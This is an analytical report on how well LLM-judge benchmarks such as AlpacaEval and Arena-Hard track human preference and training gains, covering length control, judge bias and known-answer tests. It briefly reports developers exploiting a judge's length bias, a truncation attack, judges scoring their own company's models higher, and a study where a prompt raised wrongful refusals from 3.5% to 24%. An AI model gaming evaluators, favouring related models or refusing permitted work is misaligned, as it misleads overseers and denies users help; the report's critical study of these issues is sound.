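Developers usually defend a judge benchmark by showing that it agrees with people. Agreement can mean that the judge and a rater pick the same one of two answers, that the judge's scores rank a set of models in the same order as human votes do, or that a gain in the judge's scores corresponds to a gain of similar size among raters. A claim that training improved a model depends on the third kind, because it compares two versions of one model. The agreement figures that leaderboards publish nearly always measure how well the two rankings match.

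### The 0.98 correlation

The best-known figure comes from Dubois and colleagues, who compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. Length control raised the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for this improvement, calculated from random resamples of the data, was 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not significant at the usual 5% level.

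If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a benchmark ranks 38 models correctly, except that it swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every model is then one place off, the squared rank differences add up to 38, and the correlation with the correct ranking is 0.996. That is higher than AlpacaEval's 0.98, even though the benchmark gets all 19 of those close comparisons wrong. At 0.98, a typical model is about two places off.

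A similar calculation applies to the size of a difference. Write a model's judge score as *J* = *H* + *b*, where *H* is the score that raters would give and *b* is the judge's error for that model. If the errors are unrelated to *H*, the ordinary correlation between *J* and *H* is

$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}(H)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SD}(H)^2+\mathrm{SD}(b)^2}}$$

With a standard deviation of 15 points for the human scores and 3 for the errors, the correlation is 0.98. But the error in the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, more than any of the leads over SimPO described earlier.

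The judge's scores for two versions of one model probably share much of their error, and the shared part cancels when we subtract one score from the other. It can stop cancelling when training or a change of decoding alters a feature that the judge responds to, such as length. In Tsai and colleagues' study, training made a model's answers more than five times as long.

### Close comparisons

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested whether agreement with human raters holds up for models of similar strength. They ranked 18 models with 12 judges and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. They then narrowed the comparison to pairs with similar Arena ratings but non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so that people could still tell the two models apart.

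Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o judging responses to AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) dropped by 0.25 when the two models were about 40 rating points apart, which means one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. A 40-point lead corresponds to about 56% of votes, which would be a respectable gain for a new training method. Gao and colleagues note that developers routinely use these benchmarks to compare versions fine-tuned from the same model, where differences are small.

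The correlation with Chatbot Arena also depends on the whole procedure, including the judge and the format of its verdict. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with simple win-or-lose verdicts, Gao and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 0.68 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.49 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.90 with win-or-lose verdicts but only 0.50 with a five-level scale. A paper that switches to a cheaper judge or a new template therefore can't rely on the 0.98. In search engine evaluation, it is also still unclear whether judges can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems, according to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025).

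Arena itself has refused to treat a gain on a judge benchmark as a gain among human voters. When Singh and colleagues showed that training on Arena data raised a model's Arena-Hard score, Arena replied that Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and no human labels and is "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The two rankings can still be highly correlated, because a benchmark can order most models correctly while exaggerating the progress of a model whose developer trained it on similar prompts.

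Raters could test a difference by comparing the old version's answers with the new one's. If people prefer the new version 60% of the time, about 200 votes on different prompts give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If they prefer it 52% of the time, the same test takes about 4,900 votes. Those votes would cost around $1,500 at the rate of $300 per thousand estimated in AlpacaEval's documentation. Many laboratories could afford that, though not for every experiment during development.

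### Agreement on single answers

Raw agreement between a judge and raters looks better than it is, because two people who chose at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed share of agreements and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

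Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human labels 79% to 85% of the time, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. That can explain only part of it, because 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70 if two verdicts are equally common. Ties probably account for much of the rest, since the agreement rate leaves out comparisons that raters called a tie, while κ apparently includes them.

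They also tested the judges on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have labels for objective correctness instead of preference.

| Judge | κ on MT-Bench (preference) | κ on JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The judges score nearly the same on matching human preferences but differ widely on judging correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A team that picked its judge by agreement with raters could easily end up with one that misses errors. The two strongest judges on correctness still reach only about 0.5 on preferences, probably not because they lack ability. People disagree about which of two acceptable answers is better, so no judge can match all of them.

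A judge's consistency doesn't show that it agrees with human raters. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts each time Norman and colleagues repeated the test. But Qwen chose the answer in one position 69% of the time and Gemini did so 63% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

Agreement is much higher on other tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items, each labeled by three people, who agreed with one another at an average κ of 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.77 on these items, compared with 0.44 on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' study. A judge's κ therefore means little without the figure for human raters on the same items. The scores of 36 judges correlated with human scores at 0.80 or above, but only 27 of those judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A judge that graded every answer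 one point too high would correlate perfectly with a human rater but rarely give the same grade.

Agreement with human raters also depends on what the judge is given. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.67 when it had a scoring guide and a model answer for each task, and at 0.49 when it had neither. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.35. AlpacaEval's judge has neither aid. In the same study, the average of five sampled scores tracked human scores slightly better than a single greedy score (0.67 compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o), which supports AlpacaEval's practice of recording the judge's probabilities.

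### Noisy votes and biased judges

Low agreement on single answers doesn't always produce a bad ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured both, using 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2025 between nine models. Five newer models judged the same pairs of answers, in both orders. The human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of models. The last column shows how often the judge picked the same winner when its own result was also significant.

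| Judge | κ with the voter | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Same winner as voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

A κ of 0.30 is low partly because the voters disagree with each other. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 65% of people would choose the same one. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a single voter 65% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.30. Averaging over many votes removes this noise. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed 25 verdicts to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 22 pairs of models, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes.

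Averaging a judge's verdicts does not remove its bias. Opus, Sonnet and Luna failed to settle on the voters' preference for 8, 6 and 16 of the 23 pairs, respectively, even with up to 100 verdicts each. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its results. Opus scored Anthropic's models about 10 points higher than voters did, while Haiku scored them about 10 points lower. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth.

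A judge's preference for one company's models would partly cancel in a comparison between two versions of the same model. So a judge could rank different companies' models badly and still measure a training gain fairly well. The reverse is also possible, and we can't tell from ranking agreement which applies.

Agreement among several judges gives limited reassurance. Han and Kim found that Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons where none of them called a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. They also cite an Arena analysis in which the voter agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have made choices that most people would reject. One vote per comparison isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

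Even this study provides little evidence about small gains. With about 120 votes per pair of models, Han and Kim could establish a winner only when the vote was at least nine points from an even split. The last column of the table excludes the ten pairs without a clear human winner, where the models were probably closest.

### Does agreement depend on the decoding setting?

Most studies of human agreement don't vary the decoding settings that produced the tested answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) is a small exception. An instruction-tuned GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters answered 100 questions at three temperatures. Nine people and two small judge models scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100.

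| Temperature of the answers | Llama 3 8B: correlation with raters | Llama 3 8B: average error | Qwen2.5 7B: correlation with raters | Qwen2.5 7B: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.17 | 32.0 | 0.31 | 22.1 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 19.1 |
| High | 0.26 | 24.3 | 0.18 | 14.7 |

With 100 answers per setting, the rise in correlation from 0.17 to 0.37 is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Tiwari treats these correlations as descriptive only.

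The evidence for a change in average error is stronger. For both judges, the error is more than seven points larger at the low temperature than at the high one, a difference of about three times the standard error implied by Tiwari's confidence intervals. Both judges also gave higher scores than people did overall. If the extra error at low temperature comes from scoring answers too high, these judges would inflate the scores of low-temperature answers, and an alignment paper could wrongly attribute the increase to training. One possible cause is that GPT-2's nonsense is fluent at low temperature and obvious at high temperature, and weak judges catch only the obvious kind.

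GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and both judges are weak, so we can learn little from these numbers about how a modern judge scores modern answers. But the design is sound, and a team could repeat it cheaply. If the judge's error is the same at each temperature, agreement with human raters measured at one temperature should hold at the others.

### What raters reward and what they miss

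A judge's closer agreement with human raters is useful only if those raters reward the quality that a paper claims to have improved. AlpacaEval's developers initially did not correct for length because the human raters in their data had a similar preference for longer responses. They added a correction after model developers began to exploit the judge in ways that Dubois and colleagues believe would probably not have worked on people.

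Voters favour longer answers. Length was the strongest style factor on Chatbot Arena and also correlated with higher win rates on Scale AI's leaderboard. Because longer answers may also be better, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang propose randomised trials in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* to measure the effect of length itself.

Votes also depend on what people ask. Coding makes up 12.4% of the prompts on Scale AI's leaderboard and reasoning tasks 4.0%. Claude models that reason before they answer beat their ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but these prompts are too rare to affect the overall ranking much, so a real improvement in difficult reasoning might barely show in the votes. The voters are not typical of the public, as 89% have a college degree and their median age is 31.

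Raters also miss factual errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowdworkers and experts found in answers from models instructed to sound more or less assertive. Crowdworkers overlooked factual errors and inconsistencies, and overlooked more of them when the answer was assertive. The instruction to be less assertive also raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so it changed more than the tone. If training makes a model sound more certain without making it more accurate, raters may still prefer the new version, and a judge that matched their choices perfectly would then prefer it too.

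Arena now supplements votes with fact-checking. Its factuality leaderboard, launched in July 2026, uses labels for more than two million claims from real conversations. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, the company extracts claims that can be checked on the web, checks each with several verifiers, and gives factuality a default weight of 25% alongside human preference. Arena warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. The right weight depends on how much accuracy matters for a given use, which votes can't determine.

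In the same month, Arena began using a reward model to give new models preliminary ratings until enough people have voted. Arena says this lets it rank a new model in hours instead of days. When a judge benchmark is checked against Arena, it matters whether the ratings come from votes, because agreement with another automatic scorer would be much weaker evidence.

Human preference is still good evidence of whether people like a model's answers, and alignment methods aim partly for helpfulness. But human preference is much weaker evidence of honesty or safety. Careful experts with time to check facts would provide better evidence than casual voters, though the min-p dispute showed that human ratings can also depend heavily on the conditions researchers choose to compare.

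### Preference rankings and tests with known answers

Feuer and colleagues compared two preference leaderboards, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, with HELM and LiveBench, which score models against known answers. They correlated the four benchmarks' scores for eight leading models.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
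| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Preference benchmarks agree with each other much better than they do with exams of knowledge and reasoning, and the exams also agree much better with each other. A critic of judges can argue that preference scores therefore largely miss knowledge and reasoning, and that a high Arena-Hard score is poor evidence of either. A defender can reply that exams don't test whether an explanation is clear or a letter has the right tone, and that preference benchmarks would be redundant if they matched exam results perfectly. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations can't show which kind of benchmark deserves more trust.

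Arena-Hard correlates less with HELM than Chatbot Arena does, but this does not by itself show that the judge is worse than human voters at recognising substance. We would expect some drop even if Arena-Hard were simply a noisy copy of the votes. Its correlation would then be about 0.81 × 0.68 = 0.55 with HELM and about 0.53 with LiveBench. The observed correlations are 0.40 and 0.51, so only the one with HELM is noticeably lower than expected.

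Eight models are too few to conclude much from that. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, and for 0.81 from about 0.2 to 1.0. Restricting the comparison to leading models also tends to lower all the correlations, because their scores are close together. All six figures compare different models from different developers, so they don't show whether training that raises one model's preference score also improves its results on tests with known answers.

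## How much of a reported gain survives correction and independent tests

Researchers can measure the effect of a round of training by scoring the same model before and after it, then ruling out other explanations for the gain one at a time. But Feuer and colleagues surveyed 19 training methods and found that the papers for eight of them relied only on language-model judges in the main text.

### The AlpacaEval leaderboard under length control

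Controlling for answer length changed the rankings on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. The table shows six of the top entries on 19 March 2024, as reported by Dubois and colleagues. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Entry | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | up 5 |
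| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | up 10 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |
| PairRM with Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | down 8 |

Two small Mistral models trained on preferences beat Claude 3 Opus on the raw score but trailed it by more than ten points after the correction. Dubois and colleagues say only that the pattern is "consistent with the hypothesis" that open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses, and the table doesn't support a stronger claim.

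A developer could produce this pattern by deliberately lengthening answers to climb the leaderboard, or without ever looking at AlpacaEval. The names of all three entries that fell include PairRM, a small model that ranks answers. If PairRM tends to rank long answers higher, as many reward models do, then training on its rankings will produce a wordy model even if the developer didn't intend it. The Yi entry may not involve preference training at all, since its name suggests that PairRM only chose among finished answers. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat is also an open model, but it wrote less than the baseline and moved up.

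Changes in rank also exaggerate some of the differences. Guanaco-13B, an older model trained only by supervised fine-tuning, fell 12 places, the most in the published rows. Its score dropped only half a point, from 3.5% to 3.0%, in a crowded part of the table.

The leaderboard can't show how much of any gain came from training, because it lists finished systems without their earlier versions. Snorkel's score also reflects both DPO and best-of-16 selection.

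### TÜLU 2 before and after DPO

Hu and colleagues compared models before and after DPO, a comparison the leaderboard lacks. They used TÜLU 2, a family of open assistants released with and without DPO at three sizes. They scored each version on ordinary AlpacaEval and on AdapAlpaca, which uses baseline answers similar in length to the ones being judged. The last column shows the gain from DPO on AdapAlpaca divided by the gain on AlpacaEval.

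| Model size | Average words | AlpacaEval win rate | AdapAlpaca win rate | Share of gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 → 283 | 3.60 → 8.33 (+4.73) | 5.84 → 9.04 (+3.20) | 68% |
| 13 billion | 193 → 277 | 4.35 → 10.82 (+6.47) | 8.07 → 13.17 (+5.10) | 79% |
| 70 billion | 184 → 267 | 7.34 → 15.67 (+8.33) | 10.94 → 17.90 (+6.96) | 84% |

DPO made the answers about 40% longer, but most of the gain remained when the baseline's answers were of similar length. Matching the length removed about 1.4 points at every model size, so the share of the gain that remained rises with model size mainly because the total gain does.

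These percentages depend on measuring the gain in points. DPO multiplied the 7-billion-parameter model's odds of winning by 2.4 on AlpacaEval and by 1.6 on AdapAlpaca. On the log-odds scale, which the Bradley-Terry formula uses, the shares of the gain that remain are 53%, 56% and 67%. The shares differ between the two scales because the untrained models start from higher scores on AdapAlpaca, where a point is a smaller change in odds. Neither scale is more correct, so there is no single percentage even for this one experiment.

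The matched comparison may also understate DPO's gain. Two of AdapAlpaca's length ranges meet at 200 words, and at all three model sizes, training moved the average answer from about 200 words or fewer to well over 200. GPT-4 Turbo's answers above 200 words are much harder to beat than its shortest ones, so training probably moved many answers into a harder comparison.

Sampling error also makes the exact shares rough. If we treat each verdict as a win or a loss, each gain has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.7 points, about as large as the 1.4 points that length matching removed. The direction is the same at all three sizes, which is encouraging.

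This is still the most direct evidence here on length, and it suggests that length explains less than half of the DPO gain in points. The rest could come from better content, or from formatting and tone that this particular judge scores highly.

### When length correction adds to a gain

Tsai and colleagues provide a second before-and-after comparison, using the same nearly greedy decoding for every model. Three rounds of their training raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's raw win rate against GPT-4o by 12.8 points and its length-controlled win rate by 13.6. The length correction therefore removed none of the gain, although the average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters. For Mistral 7B, 11.7 points of the 13.1-point raw gain remained after correction, although its answers became more than five times as long.

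AlpacaEval's regression works poorly for a model that lengthens nearly all its answers, so this result doesn't show that length hardly mattered. Two other results from the same study show that the regression can produce strange output.

The first comes from ordinary DPO on a fixed set of preference data. Against an older GPT-4, this training lowered Llama's raw win rate by about eight points, from 62.2% to 54.1%, but raised its length-controlled win rate by about 17 points, from 49.6% to 66.4%. Both scores used the same answers, judge and opponent, and the average answer length hardly changed with training.

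The second comes from a test of which parts of the method matter. The full method and a version without GPT-4o's reference answers had almost equal raw win rates against GPT-4o, 41.8% and 40.9%. Controlling for length widened the gap, to 43.9% and 37.0%, even though the full method's answers were twice as long, at 5,324 characters on average.

One possible cause is runaway answers, like the 5% in the main Llama run that reached or approached the length limit. If such answers usually lose, the regression will estimate that length hurts this model and predict a higher score at equal length. The truncation attack deliberately creates a similar distortion, but with losing answers that are short instead of long. Tsai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they say they have not validated the correction for answers this long. A length-controlled gain is therefore not a safe lower bound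 on the real gain.

### A judge that helped with the training

In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, rated the training candidates and then judged the results, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to write like GPT-4o. They also ran a partial check in which a larger open model from the same family replaced GPT-4o as the rater during training.

| Model in training | Replacement rater | Length-controlled gain against GPT-4o | Length-controlled gain against older GPT-4 |
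|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.4 points, instead of 13.6 | 9.3 points, instead of 20.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large | 9.5 points, instead of 11.7 | 20.3 points, instead of 19.8 |

Llama kept between 45% and 62% of its gain, while Mistral kept 82% against one opponent and all of it against the other. A judge that favours models it helped train would explain Llama's smaller gain, but so would GPT-4o being a better rater than Llama 3.1 70B. Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the reference answers in these runs, and GPT-4o was always the final judge.

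They name an independent judge, a comparison at matched length and a check on standard capability tests among the most important additions. Without these, the most surprising result in the study is hard to interpret. The trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 45.3%, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is almost nine times its size, scored 41.4%. The smaller model might be a better assistant for everyday questions, or it might merely produce answers that GPT-4o rates more highly.

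### SOS-Bench

Tests with known answers don't depend on a judge's preferences. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests of this kind, with 152,380 items in total, into SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"), which scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety separately. They tested models after supervised fine-tuning on three public datasets (Tulu, Magpie and UltraChat), and again after DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-rated answers.

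| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

Every time, DPO raised the Arena-Hard score, by 4.6 to 22.8 points, and lowered the world knowledge score, by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The knowledge losses are small but exceed the 95% margin of error for a difference, which is about 0.7 points. The changes in instruction following could all be noise, because only 740 of the 152,380 items test it, which leaves a margin of about five points.

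Safety improved by five points for the Magpie model and by about half a point for the other two. The UltraChat figure is doubtful because a second table in the same paper lists its safety score after DPO as 46.8, which would be a loss of 1.1 points.

The comparison between Magpie and Tulu is more worrying for judge benchmarks than any of the DPO results. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the Magpie model scored four times as high as the Tulu model on Arena-Hard but was worse on knowledge, instruction following and safety. After DPO, it led by 28 points and was still worse on all three. Magpie's developers built their dataset by prompting an aligned model, so the fine-tuned model may have picked up that model's style more than its abilities.

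Supervised fine-tuning had larger and broader benefits. Feuer and colleagues found that dataset size and prompt variety best predicted improvement on all three SOS-Bench scores, and that instruction following improved most. Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't follow this pattern. Variety mattered even for narrow skills. A model fine-tuned on 400,000 maths examples from the MetaMath dataset averaged 3.3% on the maths tests, while Llama 3 Instruct, which had broader training, averaged 13.8%.

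Feuer and colleagues also repeated the preference stage of the UltraChat model with other methods. KTO learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, ORPO merges fine-tuning and preference training, R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO, and IPO changes DPO's loss function.

| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
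| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

The starting model's Arena-Hard score is 4.4 here and 9.2 in the other table, so the size of the judge-score gain is uncertain, but the order of the methods is still informative. The three methods with the highest judge scores had the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. IPO ranked first on judge score, last on both of these measures, and first on safety. These results suggest a trade-off but don't prove one, because they cover only five methods with one run of each.

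### What SOS-Bench measures

Feuer and colleagues want SOS-Bench to measure whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless, three aims that Anthropic popularised. They use instruction following to measure helpfulness, safety tests to measure harmlessness, and world knowledge to measure honesty, reasoning that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it.

Telling the truth requires knowledge, but honesty is a different property. A model that admits it doesn't know an answer is being honest, though it gets no credit on an exam, and a well-informed model can still mislead. The world-knowledge score also covers maths, coding and logic puzzles. A loss of 1.8 points is therefore evidence that the model became slightly worse at exams, but very weak evidence about whether it became less honest.

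The published error margins suggest that every item in the safety score counts equally. If so, a single test of social bias, BBQ, makes up 45% of the score. Another test, WMDP, asks about dangerous subjects such as weapons and gives credit for wrong answers, so a model can score as safer by losing knowledge. WMDP makes up less than 3% of the safety items, too few to affect the score much here.

Feuer and colleagues count one model as better aligned than another only if it does better on all three scores. Each preference-trained model does worse than its starting model on at least one score, so none meets this standard. The standard is demanding, though, and most of the starting models don't do better than their trained versions on all three scores either.

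### Tests that don't depend on decoding

In a more recent paper introducing HyPO, Yuan and colleagues tested four starting models before and after training with DPO, SimPO and HyPO, using the same prompts and decoding settings throughout. Five of their six tests are multiple-choice, which the testing software normally scores by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, without generating an answer. Temperature, answer length and best-of-n selection therefore can't affect these scores.

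Scores on the MMLU exam fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by at most 1.6 points. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems and the only test that requires written answers, fell in nine, by up to 4.5 points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by more than five points and once by 12.3.

The models may have been trained on TruthfulQA questions, which weakens a result that would otherwise be the best evidence here that preference training improves something close to honesty. Yuan and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, and Tsai and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the sources of UltraFeedback's prompts, so the training data included test questions unless someone had removed them from the version used. Some of the improvement may still be real, because UltraFeedback's ratings also reward truthfulness directly. A truthfulness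 test with new questions would show whether it is.

The same study shows that a lead on judge benchmarks predicts little about results on the other tests. The table gives HyPO's lead over DPO for each starting model.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average of the six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, raw weights | +10.2 | +6.0 | +0.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | +3.8 | +9.8 | +1.3 |
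| Llama 3 8B, raw weights | +10.4 | +10.5 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | +8.6 | +3.7 | −0.5 |

HyPO's largest leads on AlpacaEval don't coincide with its largest leads on the six tests. It had the highest average on those tests for three of the four starting models, but its GSM8K scores contradict Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that it maintains or improves performance on all six relative to the methods they compared it with. Those scores were below DPO's for three starting models, by up to five points, and below the starting model's score in all four cases.

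Song and colleagues found something similar when they tested preference-trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. KTO and SimPO lowered its performance on MMLU, and SimPO helped little on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, so the MMLU losses don't occur only under multiple-choice scoring. The two studies aren't fully independent, because both used some checkpoints that SimPO's developers released.

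Yuan and colleagues' tests cover neither safety nor instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. SOS-Bench covers both, but only for models from 2024.

### The case for preference training

Defenders of preference training can answer that these exams measure the wrong thing, because developers use preference data mainly to make a model helpful and pleasant to deal with. A multiple-choice exam can't measure whether a cover letter strikes the right tone or an explanation suits a beginner. On this view, losing a point of world knowledge is acceptable if people prefer the assistant's answers, and nobody should expect DPO to teach new facts.

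Several findings support this argument. Most of TÜLU 2's gain in points remained when the baseline answers were of similar length. DPO's gain in Kim and colleagues' results is much too large to come from temperature alone, as noted earlier. The knowledge losses are small, and they were found in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly trained on a single preference dataset. Feuer and colleagues did not test larger models, but they cite earlier work that found such losses only in small ones.

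However, the argument doesn't support the broader claims in papers on preference optimisation, which include better reasoning and accuracy. Exams do measure those. A team that defends its method by saying it targeted only tone should claim only an improvement in tone.

The evidence on helpfulness itself is also incomplete. A gain that remains after length correction is still a gain in a judge's opinion, and the Magpie results show how far that opinion can differ from other measures. Checkable instructions come closest to testing helpfulness without a judge, but SOS-Bench has too few of them to detect a two-point change. Preference training may therefore make models considerably more helpful, but much of the gain may also be style.

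### Why no single percentage can be given

None of the studies cited here separates the effects of training, decoding, length and selection in one design. Song and colleagues come closest, since they tested several training methods with both greedy decoding and sampling, and their AlpacaEval scores include a length correction. But they studied best-of-n separately and didn't compare raw with corrected scores for the trained models.

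It would be wrong to multiply the 68% to 84% of a gain that survives length matching by the 62% to 82% that survives a change of rater and conclude that 42% to 69% survives both. The percentages come from different models, training methods and opponents. The two losses may also overlap, because training a model with a rater that favors long answers will make its answers longer.

A complete experiment would test every combination of old or new weights, two decoding settings, and one answer or the best of 16, which makes eight sets of answers. Judging each set against both the usual baseline and a length-matched one would give 16 scores from 12,880 verdicts. At the early GPT-4 price used earlier in this report, the verdicts would cost about $180, and generating the answers would cost extra.

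Even then, the share due to training would probably be a range. In the earlier two-by-two example, training accounted for 4 or 5 of the 11 points, depending on the decoding setting. Four factors can be switched from the old conditions to the new ones in 24 different orders, and training's share can depend on the order.

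## Reporting rules that would make scores comparable across decoding settings

Few teams will run every combination of weights, decoding and selection for each new training method, but teams can still publish enough detail for readers to check whether something other than training produced a gain. Each item in the table guards against a problem described in the earlier sections.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
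|---|---|
| Temperature, truncation rule, repetition penalty, length limit, system prompt and software version, for every system | Switching from greedy decoding to sampling moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct up 2.4 points on AlpacaEval and down 5.1 on Arena-Hard |
| Scores for competing methods from the team's own reruns | Published AlpacaEval scores for that one model range from 22.9% to 29.2% |
| Several answers per prompt | Two single runs of identical weights typically differ by about a point |
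| The number of training and decoding settings tried for each method | The best of ten equally good runs scores about 1.4 points too high |
| The number of answers drawn per prompt, the selector, and the number of model versions tested | Best-of-16 added 3.9 length-controlled points to Samba-CoE |
| Mean answer length, with raw and length-controlled scores | One DPO run lost 8 raw points and gained 17 length-controlled points |
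| The judge's exact version, prompt, sampling settings and answer order | Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4o a preference for padded answers |

A length limit matters only if answers reach it, so a paper should also report the share that did. Lushtaku and colleagues do this for the open models they tested. Qwen3.5-9B used up its budget of 32,768 reasoning tokens in 10.7% of its answers, and EuroLLM-1.7B reached its limit of 4,096 tokens in 24.1%. Many of these answers looked degenerate, so a higher limit might not have helped.

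Reporting only the judge model's name is not enough either. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge by its weights, chat template, scoring instructions, decoding settings, serving software and the program that reads its verdicts, so changing any of these makes it a different judge. Lushtaku and colleagues expect that scores from different versions of JudgeArena, their own evaluation tool, will mostly not be comparable, which is a good reason to rerun competing methods.

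### Uncertainty over prompts and answers

A three-point gain on 805 prompts might have come out differently with other prompts, other answers from the same models, or another judge. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for prompts and answers. With *n* prompts and *K* answers to each, the standard error of an average score satisfies

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompt}}+\frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{K}\right)$$

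Here *V*_prompt is the variance of the model's expected score across prompts, and *V*_answer is the average variance among its answers to the same prompt. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while drawing more answers per prompt shrinks only the second.

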